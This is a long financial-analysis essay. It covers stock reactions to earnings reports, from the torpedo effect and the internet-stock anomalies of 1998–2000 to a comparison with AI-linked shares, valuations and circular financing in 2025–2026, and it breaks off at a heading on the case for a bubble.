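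Skinner and Sloan (2002), in *Earnings Surprises, Growth Expectations, and Stock Returns*, tested the second explanation on the quarterly results of American companies from 1984 to 1996. They ranked companies from value to growth by price relative to book value, sorted the results by whether profit beat, missed or matched the analysts' consensus, and compared the shares' returns. Growth companies missed the consensus at least as often as they beat it. Shares that ranked higher on growth fell further after a miss but did not rise further after a beat. Once Skinner and Sloan allowed for these larger falls, no difference remained between the returns of growth and value shares. Researchers now call this pattern the torpedo effect, after the "earnings torpedo" in the paper's subtitle.

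High expectations can produce this pattern even when investors make no mistake. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if its fast growth continues and $40 if it doesn't, and investors see a 90 percent chance that it will. The price is $94. Because investors already expect good news, a good report raises the chance only to 95 percent and the price to $97, a gain of 3 percent. A bad report lowers the chance to 70 percent and the price to $82, a loss of 13 percent.

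For the price to be fair, though, good reports must be four times as common as bad ones in this example, so that the many small gains make up for the rare large loss. If the two were equally common, shareholders would lose an average of almost 5 percent per report. Large falls in growth companies' shares can therefore fit a fair price, but only if they are much rarer than the small rises. If they are as common, investors were too optimistic.

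### Later tests

Jeff Payne and Wayne Thomas argued in 2003 that Skinner and Sloan's result came from rounding. The forecast database they used adjusted past earnings per share for later share splits and rounded them to the cent. If a company missed by 2 cents and later split each share into eight, the miss became a quarter of a cent, which the database rounded to zero. Growth companies split their shares often, so many of their small misses were not counted as misses. With unrounded figures, Payne and Thomas no longer found that growth shares fell unusually far.

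In *The Torpedo Effect*, Payne and Thomas later measured shares' three-day returns, minus the market's, for 87,870 quarterly reports from 1985 to 2006.

| Profit compared with the latest analyst forecast | Average return |
|---|---|
| Missed by more than 3 cents | −2.0% |
| Missed by 1 to 3 cents | −1.4% |
| Matched, or beat by up to 2 cents | +0.1% |
| Beat by more than 2 cents | +2.1% |

Large misses and large beats move share prices by almost the same amount in opposite directions. Payne and Thomas found no unusual penalty for a narrow miss, even after allowing for the size of the surprise, and about 40 percent of the companies that narrowly missed outperformed the market. The results were similar for growth and value shares. However, Payne and Thomas left out the most extreme 1 percent of price moves in each direction every year, and stories of shares collapsing after an earnings miss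 come largely from such moves.

In *Short-Sales Constraints, Investor Disagreement, and the Asymmetric Market Reaction to Earnings News* (2010), Mashruwala, Mashruwala and Sarath also used the unrounded forecasts and found the effect again, but only in some shares. Their explanation depends on short selling, in which an investor borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. When investors disagree about a company and pessimists can't easily sell short, the optimists set the price. A bad report then lowers the price both because of the news itself and because it corrects the optimism, while a good report leads to no such correction. Where short selling was difficult and disagreement was high, shares lost 6.91 percent on bad news and gained 3.33 percent on good news, after allowing for the size of the surprise. Where short selling was easy, they found no asymmetry,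 and growth and value shares behaved alike.

Difficulty borrowing stock to short probably doesn't explain Intel's fall, because its shares were among the most heavily traded in the world. But the same paper notes that about 70 percent of mutual funds prohibit short selling, so many professional investors who doubted Intel's price could only avoid the shares.

### Whether the AI-era cases fit

Some recent falls, such as Alphabet's after it missed the profit consensus in October 2026, fit Skinner and Sloan's account. According to NBC Chicago, Intel fell 26 percent on 2 August 2024, its worst day since 1974, after a large miss.

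Other cases contradict it if we use the study's measure of surprise. Nvidia and Microsoft fell after beating the consensus, and Oracle rose 36 percent after narrowly missing it. The falls at Nvidia and Meta were also not clearly larger than the rises. These companies' shares are easy to sell short, so Mashruwala and colleagues would expect no asymmetry.

The consensus for the quarter just ended may be the wrong benchmark for measuring an earnings surprise. Intel's profit for the third quarter of 2000 beat the final consensus by 3 cents a share, but a study that covers only the three days around the October report would miss the September fall in its share price. Downing and Sharpe (2003) found that companies gained nothing for their shareholders by talking forecasts down and then beating them, and that in many cases the tactic backfired.

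Guidance is a more likely explanation, as the study by Hand and colleagues suggests, but Nvidia's guidance also beat the consensus before several of its falls. Even allowing for Nvidia's habit of guiding low, its revenue was about as expected in February 2026 and better than expected in November, and the shares fell both times. The expectations that mattered may have been about AI spending several years ahead, for which nobody publishes a consensus. Without one, anyone can attribute a fall to disappointment afterwards, which makes the claim that growth shares fall on disappointment impossible to test.

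## Internet stocks around their earnings reports, 1998 to 2000

Unlike Intel, most internet companies of the late 1990s had no profits for analysts to forecast, so their share prices depended almost entirely on guesses about distant years. Two internet companies went public in 1994 and raised less than $65 million in total, while 192 went public in 1999 and raised more than $14 billion. Few internet companies were large enough to move an index, but researchers have studied their shares as a group, which avoids relying on single cases that journalists picked for being dramatic.

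### What investors used instead of profit

The price-earnings ratio is useless for a company that loses money, so analysts looked at revenue and website traffic instead. They counted unique visitors (the different people who came to a site in a month) and page views (the pages those people opened). They hoped that a site with a large audience would later find ways to earn money from it.

Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000), in *The eyeballs have it*, found no significant link between an internet company's share price and its net income, the profit or loss left after all costs. Higher gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods or services sold, was associated with higher share prices, and visitors and page views explained some of the remaining differences. A likely reason is that a loss can result from either weak demand or heavy advertising to win customers, and gross profit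 excludes advertising costs.

Investors therefore took some account of the companies' financial reports. The result shows what they paid for, but not whether it was worth the price. Other researchers found that a site's traffic was only weakly related to its sales.

Small pieces of news moved internet stocks sharply. The search company Infoseek doubled its quarterly revenue to $29.6 million, but one analyst had expected $34.6 million and cut his forecasts for the next six months. The shares fell 24 percent to about $60, according to Internet News' *Earnings Worries Take Big Toll On Internet Stocks*. @Home, which sold internet access over cable television lines, fell 13 percent to $159 even though its results met forecasts. In January 2000 Amazon fell 15 percent in a day and was soon 41 percent below the previous month's peak. Internet News' *Fasten Your Seat Belts* described the fall as odd,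 since Amazon had not changed its strategy of spending heavily to grow.

### A rise before the report and a fall after it

In mid-July 1999, investors were bidding up many internet shares before the companies reported earnings, according to *Internets End Higher Ahead of Earnings* (Afzali, 1999). Shares of Inktomi, which made search software, rose 2.6 percent on 14 July, when the company was due to report after the close. Analysts expected a loss of 12 cents a share, compared with 13 cents a year earlier.

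Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2003), in *Anomalous stock returns around Internet firms' earnings announcements*, studied internet companies' quarterly reports from January 1998 to August 2000. They subtracted the market's return from each share's return over ten trading days, five before the report and five after.

From the start of that window to the first trade after the report, the average share gained 4.9 percent. It then lost 6.4 percent by the close of the fifth day, according to the summary in *Internet chat, disagreement, retail trading, and stock returns around earnings announcements* (Berkman and Koch, 2003). An investor who held the share throughout lost almost 2 percent, but one who sold at the first trade after the report and then bet on a fall would have made about 11 percent in ten days, before trading costs.

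Prices rose another 1.6 percent overnight, when the report came out, and began to fall once the market opened. This pattern appeared in every quarter of the period, whether the overall market was rising or falling.

Neither good news nor a reward for risk explains both the rise in prices and the fall a day later. Good news, even if some of it had leaked, would not make prices fall, and Trueman and colleagues found little evidence that the contents of the reports explained the returns. Risk is a better explanation for the rise, because investors who hold a share through a report take on extra uncertainty and may earn a reward for it, as Savor and Wilson found for companies in general. But a reward for risk can't explain the later fall, when investors lost money.

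Similar but smaller movements appear elsewhere. The table gives average returns, minus the market's movement, for reports released while the exchange was closed.

| Shares | Period | Five days before, to first trade after | Next five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet companies | Jan 1998 to Aug 2000 | +4.9% | −6.4% |
| 206 technology companies | 1998 | +1.8% | −2.4% |
| The 1 percent of American shares that had risen most in the past year | 1993 to 2005 | +3.1% | −3.1% |

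The last row matters most for comparison with later periods. It covers companies of every kind, so the pattern may apply to shares that have recently soared rather than to internet stocks in particular. Trading costs would have reduced the gain. For the past winners in that row, the gap between buying and selling prices took about half of the return.

### Who was buying

Trueman and colleagues concluded that price pressure caused at least part of the pattern, meaning that buying and selling moved prices without new information about the companies. Trades started by buyers became more common before the reports, and those started by sellers became more common afterwards. The researchers could not explain why so many people wanted to buy before the reports.

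Internet companies often had few shares available to trade, which would have made it easier for buying or selling pressure to move their prices. A company typically sold only 15 to 20 percent of its shares when it listed, and its founders and early investors usually could not sell theirs for six months. A third of the earnings reports in the 2003 study came within six months of the company's listing.

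The average company in that study was worth about $5 billion. By the estimates in the DeepSeek section, buying 1 percent of a company's shares raises the price by 1 to 2 percent, so a 5 percent rise would take net purchases of $125 million to $250 million. If only a fifth of the shares could trade, and the estimates applied to that fifth, $25 million to $50 million would be enough.

Berkman and Koch based their explanation of the buying on Edward Miller's 1977 argument that optimists set the price where short selling is difficult, so more disagreement means a higher price. An approaching report gives people more to disagree about, and its publication settles some of the disagreement. The price should therefore rise beforehand and drop afterwards, whatever the report contains. Mashruwala and colleagues later used Miller's argument to explain falls after bad news.

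To test this, the study measured disagreement by counting the daily messages about each company on Silicon Investor, a discussion site for technology shares that charged people to post, on the theory that investors who agree have little to write about. The smaller movements in the table's second row come from the study's 691 earnings reports from 1998. Shares whose message counts rose more before a report also gained more before it and lost more after it.

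The count of messages measures attention at least as well as disagreement. People may buy the shares they have been reading about, which is how other researchers explained the pattern among past winners. Either way, small investors seem to have been central. Berkman and Koch counted trades of $20,000 or less as small investors' trades. Both small and large traders bought before the reports, but on the day after, small traders were still buying on balance while large ones had begun to sell. The rise and the fall were both bigger in shares where small trades made up more of the total.

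### Companies that added "dotcom" to their names

Rau, a finance professor who has written three papers on company name changes, says academics consider them essentially cosmetic. He and two co-authors tested this on companies that took an internet name, such as "something.com", during the boom.

*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) reports that shares of companies switching to dot-com names gained about 74 percent more than expected in the ten days around the announcement of the name change. The gain did not fade afterwards, and it was about the same whether the company did most of its business online or hardly any.

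Investors may have been paying for a new strategy that the new name announced. If so, the shares of companies with little internet business, for which the change of direction was largest, should have reacted differently from those of companies that had always worked online. The shares did not fall later, which is a problem for the view that the gain was a mistake, but this may only mean that internet shares in general stayed expensive for as long as Cooper and colleagues followed them. A few very large gains at tiny companies may also account for much of the 74 percent average.

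### The market value of 3Com without Palm

Proving that a share price is wrong requires knowing the right price, and nobody knew that for internet companies. 3Com's sale of Palm shares avoids this problem because the test only requires subtracting the value of 3Com's remaining Palm stake from 3Com's own market value.

Palm made hand-held computers and belonged to 3Com, a profitable maker of computer network equipment. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 percent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95 percent to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share was a claim on 1.525 Palm shares plus everything else 3Com owned, including more than $10 a share in cash and securities, so it should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

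The closing prices after Palm's first day of trading come from Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*.

| | Per share of 3Com |
|---|---|
| Palm shares due: 1.525 × $95.06 | $144.97 |
| Price of 3Com | $81.81 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com | −$63.16 |

At Palm's share price, 3Com's stake in Palm was worth about $50 billion, but all of 3Com, including that stake, was worth less than $30 billion. This implied a value of about −$22 billion for the rest of 3Com. 3Com's shares had fallen that day from $104.13.

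In principle, an investor could buy 100 shares of 3Com for $8,181, borrow 152.5 shares of Palm and sell them for $14,497. Once 3Com handed out its Palm shares to its shareholders, the investor could use them to repay the loan, keeping $6,316 in cash and 100 shares of a profitable company. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times both wrote about the error the next day, yet the rest of 3Com had a negative market value for about two months.

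3Com might have cancelled the plan, which needed approval from the tax authorities. The implied value turned positive the day after 3Com announced that approval. But if 3Com had cancelled, it would still have owned the Palm shares, so this risk can hardly explain a gap of $22 billion.

Palm's options also suggest that its shares were overpriced, and this evidence doesn't depend on the plan. Buying a put and selling a call with the same fixed price and expiry date has the same effect as selling the share short. On 17 March Palm cost $55.25, but through options expiring in November, investors could sell it for only $39.12 or buy it for $42.62. Buyers who paid $55.25 were overpaying compared with the options market, and Lamont and Thaler suspect that many of them didn't know that market existed.

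### Why the errors lasted

The 3Com trade failed mainly because Palm shares were hard to borrow. The brokers and institutions that controlled most of Palm's public shares generally agreed not to lend them at first, and the supply grew slowly. Shares sold short equaled 19 percent of Palm's public shares in the first monthly count, 45 percent a month later and 148 percent by July. The figure can pass 100 percent because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again. As short selling grew, the implied value of 3Com's other businesses recovered.

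Borrowing Palm shares was also expensive. The highest known fee was 35 percent a year, and option prices implied a cost of 147 percent. One rational explanation for Palm's high price is that owners could earn large fees by lending their shares. Lamont and Thaler answer that every share must end up with somebody who is not lending it out. At the peak, people who earned no fee held $2.5 billion of Palm shares, and they had paid too much.

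Palm was an extreme case, but other technology companies showed the same pattern. Lamont and Thaler looked for every American sale from 1996 to 2000 in which a parent company sold less than a fifth of a subsidiary and promised to distribute the rest to its shareholders. They found 18, and in six of them the parent clearly had a negative value once its stake in the subsidiary was subtracted. All six were technology companies. By the day after the parent confirmed the distribution, the six subsidiaries had lost an average of 47 percent and the parents 17 percent, which suggests that the subsidiaries had been overpriced, rather than the parents underpriced.

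Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania* (2003), extended the argument to internet shares in general. They documented substantial limits on short selling and examined what happened when lock-ups, which are early investors' promises not to sell, expired. If a fifth of a company's shares trade and the rest are locked up, the end of the lock-up increases the possible supply fivefold. Many of the potential sellers would also know the company well and have most of their wealth in it. Ofek and Richardson found that long-run returns after lock-ups ended were as much as 33 percentage points worse than those of comparable investments. They linked the collapse of internet shares in 2000 to the unprecedented number of lock-ups ending and to selling by insiders.

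*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* disputes this last step, finding little evidence that newly released shares caused the reversal of March 2000 or the peaks of individual shares. Institutions bought until the day before a share peaked and then sold quickly, while individuals kept buying. Institutions were also net buyers of the six overpriced subsidiaries, so small investors were not solely to blame for Palm's price. Christopher Geczy and colleagues concluded in 2002 that short selling, though sometimes costly, was feasible for most people who wanted to bet against internet shares. Limits on short selling, visible in both prices and lending fees, were decisive at Palm, but they look more like one cause among several for the sector as a whole.

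If professional investors could bet against these shares, they must have had some other reason not to. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds instead held a great deal of technology stock as prices rose, then reduced their holdings in particular shares before those shares fell, avoiding much of the decline.

The funds had reason to doubt the prices. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate by Ofek and Richardson that internet share prices implied profit growth of about 3,000 percent over ten years, or about 41 percent a year. The estimate assumed that the companies already had the profit margins of established businesses and that investors required no return on their money. If investors wanted 10 percent a year, profit would have had to grow by 55 percent a year.

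A fund that bet against such prices too early could lose everything. Suppose a fund with $100 million sells short $50 million of a share that is worth a quarter of its price. If the share price triples before it collapses, the fund loses its $100 million and has to close the position, although its judgement was correct. Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* explains that a rational investor who expects others to keep buying does better to join them and sell early.

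The funds' good timing could mean that they recognized the shares were overpriced, or that they thought the prices fair and sold when the news changed. The second explanation seems weaker because there was little new information. Internet shares lost 45 percent in ten weeks in the spring of 2000, and accounting researchers found only modest evidence that new earnings, forecasts or web traffic figures were responsible. The companies' 1999 annual reports, which had been public for some time, explained the falls better. Investors seem to have reassessed information they already had, much as they did in January 2025 with DeepSeek's week-old model.

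### Which AI-linked shares resemble them

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have large profits, and nearly all their shares trade freely. Investors who think one of them is overpriced can bet against it cheaply. Nvidia's shares in 2026 also did not follow the pattern of internet stocks, which tended to rise before earnings reports and fall afterward. Nvidia fell for seven sessions in a row before its August report and rose after it, and in November it fell both before and after.

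The companies that rent out AI chips are a closer match. CoreWeave, the best known, was still losing money when it listed in March 2025 at $40 a share, and it was trading above $180 by June. On 12 August it reported a loss of about $290 million on quarterly revenue of about $1.2 billion, which was roughly three times the year-earlier figure and more than analysts had forecast. The shares fell 21 percent the next day and another 15 percent the day after.

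The lock-up on CoreWeave's early investors was about to end that same week. A fall just before a date known in advance fits Ofek and Richardson's account if traders were selling ahead of the insiders. But the loss was also larger than analysts had expected, and the two events came too close together to separate their effects. Unlike the internet companies, CoreWeave has substantial sales under long contracts, and its quarterly revenue was about 40 times Infoseek's. It is unclear whether those sales will ever cover the cost of the chips and the interest on its debt.

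SoundHound AI, a small, loss-making voice recognition software company, looks more like the companies with new names. In February 2024 its shares rose 67 percent in a day after a regulatory filing showed that Nvidia owned less than $4 million of them, although Nvidia had first invested in 2017. The rise added far more to SoundHound's market value than Nvidia's stake was worth. A year later the shares fell 28 percent after another filing showed that Nvidia had sold its stake. Investors may have taken the stake as a sign of future business from Nvidia, but neither filing contained any information about SoundHound's sales.

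CoreWeave and SoundHound are famous because their shares moved so far, so they aren't evidence of how a typical unprofitable AI company trades around its reports. Broader studies suggest that the old pattern persists in a weaker form. Ertan, Karolyi, Kelly and colleagues (2020) sorted companies by how their shares had done on recent reporting days. Those with the best record tended to rise before the next report and fall after it, as though investors expected another jump. In the days before the reports, buying them and selling short those with the worst record earned about 0.16 percent a day.

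Investors now use social media for some of what they did on message boards in 1998. Lopez Avila, Martineau and Mondria (2024) find, in *Social Media and the Distortion of Price Revelation*, that social media attention before an earnings report is too optimistic and does not predict results. It attracts buyers who raise the share price by 0.58 percent, and the price starts to fall back on the day of the announcement. The rise is about an eighth as large as the one among internet companies in 1998 to 2000, and far smaller than the moves of 5 to 15 percent that often follow an AI-exposed company's report.

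## Valuations, profits, volatility and financing in the two periods

Most internet companies of 1999 lost money, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet earn tens of billions of dollars a quarter. People who think the AI boom differs from the dot-com boom usually cite this difference first. But Cisco, Intel and Microsoft were also very profitable in 2000, and their shares still lost more than half their value.

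### The two markets side by side

The table uses two versions of the price-earnings ratio for the S&P 500. The forward ratio divides the index by the profit analysts expect over the next twelve months. The long-run ratio, which the economist Robert Shiller made popular, divides the index by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years.

| Measure | March 2000 | October 2026 peak | Early December 2026 |
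|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1,527 | 7,818 | 7,297 |
| Forward ratio | about 25 | 19.5 (4 September) | about 17 |
| Long-run ratio | 43 | 40 (9 September) | about 38 |
| S&P 500 profit growth, that year and the next | 9%, then −31% | 34%, then 16% expected | 34%, then 16% expected |
| Leading company's price ÷ yearly profit | Cisco, 151 | Nvidia, 27 | Nvidia, 12 to 13 |
| Its profit growth over a year | about 50% | 120% | more than 100% |
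| Average move that options implied for a chip maker's report | Intel, 7.7% (April) | Nvidia, 5.4% (August) | Nvidia, 8.5% (November) |
| New listings | 380 in the year | — | — |
| Borrowing for networks or data centres | close to $1tn of debt (2002) | about $450bn issued in the year | over $4tn of debts and commitments |

The 2026 index levels come from *Wall Street's 2027 outlook for the stock market* (Ro, 2026) and *US MARKET CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). The September forward ratio comes from *Earnings Insight* (FactSet, 2026), and the September long-run ratio from *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026). The December forward ratio divides the index by the 2027 earnings of $427.70 a share that analysts expected, according to *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (MarketWatch, 2026). The December long-run ratio is the September ratio adjusted only for the change in the index. Siblis Research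 (2026) puts the long-run ratio at 35.1 in October, so the choice of data can shift it by several points.

In autumn 2026 the market was nearly as expensive as in March 2000 on the long-run ratio, but much cheaper on the forward ratio. The two disagree because profits have risen so fast. A long-run ratio of 38 implies an average profit of about $190 a share over the past ten years, while companies were on course to earn $367 in 2026, almost twice as much. In 2000 the year's profit was about 1.6 times the ten-year average. Using the forward ratio means assuming that today's profits will last, while using the long-run ratio means assuming that they will fall back towards the average.

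In 2000 investors paid about 25 times the profit that analysts expected, but S&P 500 profits fell 31 percent in 2001, so they had paid 39 times what companies earned that year. If profits fell by the same percentage in 2027, the index would stand at 29 times profit instead of 17. Ordinary forecasting errors matter much less. MarketWatch reports that analysts' start-of-year forecasts were 5.9 percent too high on average over the past 25 years, and correcting for that raises the December ratio only from 17 to 18.

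Interest rates also complicate the comparison. John Butters of the data company FactSet put the forward ratio at 23.1 on 29 October 2025. By 5 November 2026 it was 17.7, according to 24/7 Wall St., its lowest in three years and below its ten-year average of 19.1. Strategists at Société Générale, whom Ro quotes, attribute the drop during 2026 partly to a one-percentage-point rise in ten-year bond yields, along with a stronger dollar and higher oil prices.

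A one-point rise in the discount rate can explain much of a fall in the price-to-earnings ratio from 23.1 to 17.7. In the simplest valuation model, profit grows at a steady rate *g* forever, shareholders receive all of it, and the ratio is 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the discount rate. At a ratio of 23.1, *r* − *g* is 4.3 percent, and raising *r* by one point lowers the ratio to 18.8. The model exaggerates the effect, since other things usually change when rates rise, but investors may have marked shares down without becoming less optimistic about AI.

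Bonds were also a more attractive alternative to shares in 2000 than in December 2026. In 2000, the forward profit on $100 of S&P 500 shares was about $4, while ten-year government bonds paid more than 6 percent. In December 2026, the forward profit was nearly $6 and the bonds paid about 5 percent.

### Cisco and Nvidia

Cisco makes equipment that directs internet traffic, and in March 2000 it briefly became the most valuable company in the world. Investors saw it as the supplier that would profit whichever internet company won, much as they later saw Nvidia in AI. The "growth needed" row below uses the formula from the first section with ten years instead of five, a later multiple of 25 and a discount rate of 10 percent.

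| | Cisco, 27 March 2000 | Nvidia, 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $80.06 | about $236 |
| Market value | about $555bn | about $5.7tn |
| Price ÷ yearly adjusted profit | 151 | 27 |
| Revenue growth over the past year | 55% | 106% |
| Yearly profit growth needed for ten years | 32% | 11% |
| Price about two months later | −29% | down more than 40% |
| Price one year later | −80% | — |

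Cisco's adjusted profit grew about 12 percent a year, from $0.53 a share in the financial year that ended in July 2000 to $1.61 ten years later. That was good for a company of its size, but far below the 32 percent a buyer at the peak needed. In early 2001 its customers stopped ordering, and revenue fell 30 percent from one quarter to the next. The shares closed below $9 in October 2002. They did not pass their 2000 record until December 2025, when yearly profit was about seven times as high and the price-to-earnings multiple had fallen from 151 to 21.

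To justify its peak share price, Nvidia needed to grow only 11 percent a year, close to what Cisco achieved after its crash. By that comparison, Nvidia was far less overpriced than Cisco had been. Yet its shares fell further in two months than Cisco's did, so its modest multiple did not protect shareholders in the short run.

A low multiple can also mean that investors expect profit to fall. Shares in makers of chips, ships and steel often look cheapest just before a slump, because profit is at its highest. If Nvidia's profit halved, a multiple of 12 or 13 would return to about 25 at the same share price, so the shares would be no bargain for buyers who expect that. The growth rate of 11 percent therefore matters less than the starting profit, which depends on whether customers keep spending as they did in 2026.

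Nvidia disclosed in February 2002 that the SEC was examining its accounting, and its shares fell 81 percent over the following year, according to Phillips (2026) in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*. The SEC closed the case after 19 months without a fine. Phillips found five large companies whose accounting inquiries became public, and all five had share prices 25 to 81 percent lower a year later. Five well-known cases are weak evidence of how shares usually respond to such inquiries, and Nvidia's fall came during the worst slump the chip industry had seen, when AMD's shares also collapsed.

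### Whether reactions to reports have grown

*The information content of earnings announcements* (Beaver, McNichols and Wang, 2018) compared how much American companies' shares moved in the three days around quarterly reports with how much they moved on other days, from 1971 to 2011. The moves around reports grew sharply relative to those on other days from 2001 onwards.

Their second paper, *Increased market response to earnings announcements in the 21st century* (2020), looked for causes in data up to 2016. Three changes explained much of the increase. Companies published guidance together with their results much more often, more analysts revised their forecasts within the same few days, and press releases contained more detailed figures. The finding fits the study by Hand and colleagues, in which guidance moved shares more than the headline profit did.

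Part of the growth in earnings-day moves may come from a change in when news reaches the market. Since October 2000 an American rule called Regulation FD has barred companies from giving important news to favoured analysts first, so news that once spread over several weeks now tends to arrive in one evening. Studies of earnings-day moves also miss reactions to warnings issued before a report, such as Intel's in September 2000.

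The measure can also rise because ordinary days become calmer. Before Intel's report in April 2000, option prices implied a standard deviation of 9.6 percent for the report day and about 3.7 percent for other days, so the report day had roughly seven times the variance of an ordinary one. A share with an ordinary daily standard deviation of 2.5 percent would reach the same ratio with a report-day figure of only 6.6 percent. Ordinary daily moves were unusually large around 2000, which held the ratio down then and helped it rise afterwards.

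Figures for 2025 and 2026 show no further trend. FactSet measures the average price change from two days before a report to two days after it.

- In the second quarter of 2025, shares rose 0.9 percent after beating the profit consensus, against a five-year average of 1.0 percent, and fell much more than usual after missing it, according to FactSet (2025).
- In the first quarter of 2026, 84 percent of companies beat the consensus, the most since 2021, but investors again punished misses more than usual, according to Butters (2026), in *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1*. Beats earned 1.1 percent, according to Index.vn.
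- In the third quarter of 2026, investors punished misses less than usual, according to FactSet (2026).

The harsher treatment of misses that Skinner and Sloan described therefore appears in some quarters and not in others. These averages don't measure how large reactions are, because rises and falls cancel out. If half the companies that beat forecasts gained 10 percent and the other half lost 8 percent, the average would be a 1 percent gain. AI-exposed companies have only a few years of reports to compare, and Nvidia's shares mostly moved less after its reports in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023 and 2024.

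### Volatility on other days

Individual companies' shares had become much more volatile well before the internet boom peaked. Campbell, Lettau, Malkiel and Xu (2001), in *Have Individual Stocks Become More Volatile?*, split the daily returns of American shares from 1962 to 1997 into market, industry and company components. The variance of the company component more than doubled, while the other two showed no trend. By the 1990s, an investor needed about 50 shares to spread risk adequately, up from about 20.

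Brandt, Brav, Graham and Kumar (2010), in *The Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle*, found that company-specific volatility had fallen back by 2007, and that its earlier rise was strongest in low-priced shares owned by individuals. They regard the rise as a speculative episode. Schwert (2002), in *Stock volatility in the new millennium*, asked why the Nasdaq became so much more volatile than the S&P 500 from 1999. He found that the reason was technology, rather than the smaller size or younger age of Nasdaq companies. Large, established technology companies were volatile too.

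That is also where the volatility of 2025 and 2026 has been. Nvidia lost 23 percent of its market value, about $900 billion, in the week to 20 November 2026, the largest weekly loss any company has had. According to Yardeni, the shares rose 31.5 percent on the next trading day, when the board reinstated Jensen Huang. They had lost most of that gain by 4 December. Nvidia's results of 17 November had beaten forecasts, so they hardly explain the fall, and no new figures came out before the rebound.

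The wider market has been steadier than in 2000. The S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent in a little over six weeks, between 6 October and 20 November 2026. In one week of April 2000, it fell 10.5 percent and the Nasdaq Composite fell 25 percent. November 2026 was the third month in a row of falls, according to ABC News' *'Gut check'* (2026).

### Suppliers that finance their customers

A company can sell more by lending its customers the money to buy. In the late 1990s Lucent, Nortel and Cisco did this for new telephone companies that banks considered too risky. Lucent's promises of loans and guarantees reached about $8 billion in 2000, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. One borrower was WinStar, which sold wireless connections to office buildings. Lucent had agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion for equipment.

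A supplier that lends customers the money to buy its equipment can report a profit before it receives any cash. Lucent recorded sales to WinStar when it delivered the equipment, in return for a promise to repay. The promise looked sound as long as investors were willing to fund WinStar. When they stopped, Lucent lost both WinStar's future orders and the money it was owed for past ones. Lucent refused WinStar another loan in April 2001, and WinStar filed for bankruptcy that month. The SEC later charged Lucent with improperly booking more than $1.1 billion of revenue in 2000, partly on sales that involved undisclosed promises to customers.

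In the AI boom, suppliers more often buy shares in their customers. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after a reorganisation in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their models largely on its chips. AMD instead gave OpenAI, its customer, the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips. AMD's share price rose 24 percent the day it announced the deal, more than after any of its recent earnings reports.

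Suppose a chip maker invests $100 million in an AI developer, which spends it all on that maker's chips. If the chips cost $25 million to make, the chip maker has $25 million less cash before tax and owns a stake in the developer. It also reports $100 million of revenue and, after tax at 20 percent, $60 million of profit. If investors assume that the sale will recur every year and pay 25 times profit, the chip maker's market value rises by $1.5 billion.

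The valuation is fair if the developer's own customers eventually pay enough to fund its purchases, but badly wrong if the money only circulates between the developer and its suppliers. OpenAI had promised to pay Oracle and Microsoft about $550 billion in total, and its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, so it could not yet pay from sales alone. A shortfall would hurt Oracle, Microsoft and Nvidia at once, as WinStar's failure hurt several lenders.

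One advantage of shares over loans is that a customer can't default on them. But suppliers have also moved towards guarantees, which work much like Lucent's loans. Nvidia's guarantees of up to $108.5 billion equal about 30 percent of its revenue over the past four quarters, a larger proportion than Lucent's. Nvidia could absorb a loss far more easily, though, because it earns that much in less than two quarters, whereas Lucent's promises amounted to more than six times its 2000 profit. This comparison somewhat overstates Nvidia's safety, because customers would be most likely to fail when its own sales were falling.

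### What the Bank of England found

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one market was now more likely to spread to others. The Bank had already reported in July that borrowing in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

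The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. AI borrowing exceeds the British government's when chip makers and data-centre operators are included. Dina's *'Not everybody always wins'* (2026) gives an earlier figure of about $450 billion, which covers AI debt of all kinds issued in the year.

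Much of the obligation doesn't appear as debt. A cloud company may set up a separate company to own a data centre, let that company borrow, and promise to rent the building or cover the lenders' losses. The Bank estimated the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion. It also thought the demand for capital might be raising real interest rates worldwide. If so, AI borrowing lowers the present value of distant AI profits by raising the rate at which investors discount them.

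American telephone companies had close to $1 trillion of debt by 2002, according to Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. That was about 9 percent of American national income. Today's $4 trillion is about 12 percent, but it includes leases and purchase commitments as well as debt. Many telephone companies in 2000 had never made a profit, whereas today's cloud companies, with the partial exception of Oracle, have large older businesses. Most of the AI developers they supply are still losing money.

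Share issues were the main source of money in 2000. Finance professor Jay Ritter, who keeps the standard count, recorded 380 American listings that year after 476 in 1999, and only about one in seven of the technology companies among them made a profit. The count for 2026 was incomplete in early December, but Bank of America strategists quoted by Ro named a growing supply of new shares among their worries for 2027. Anthropic's shares already trade, and other large listings would compete for the same investors' money.

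### The case for a bubble

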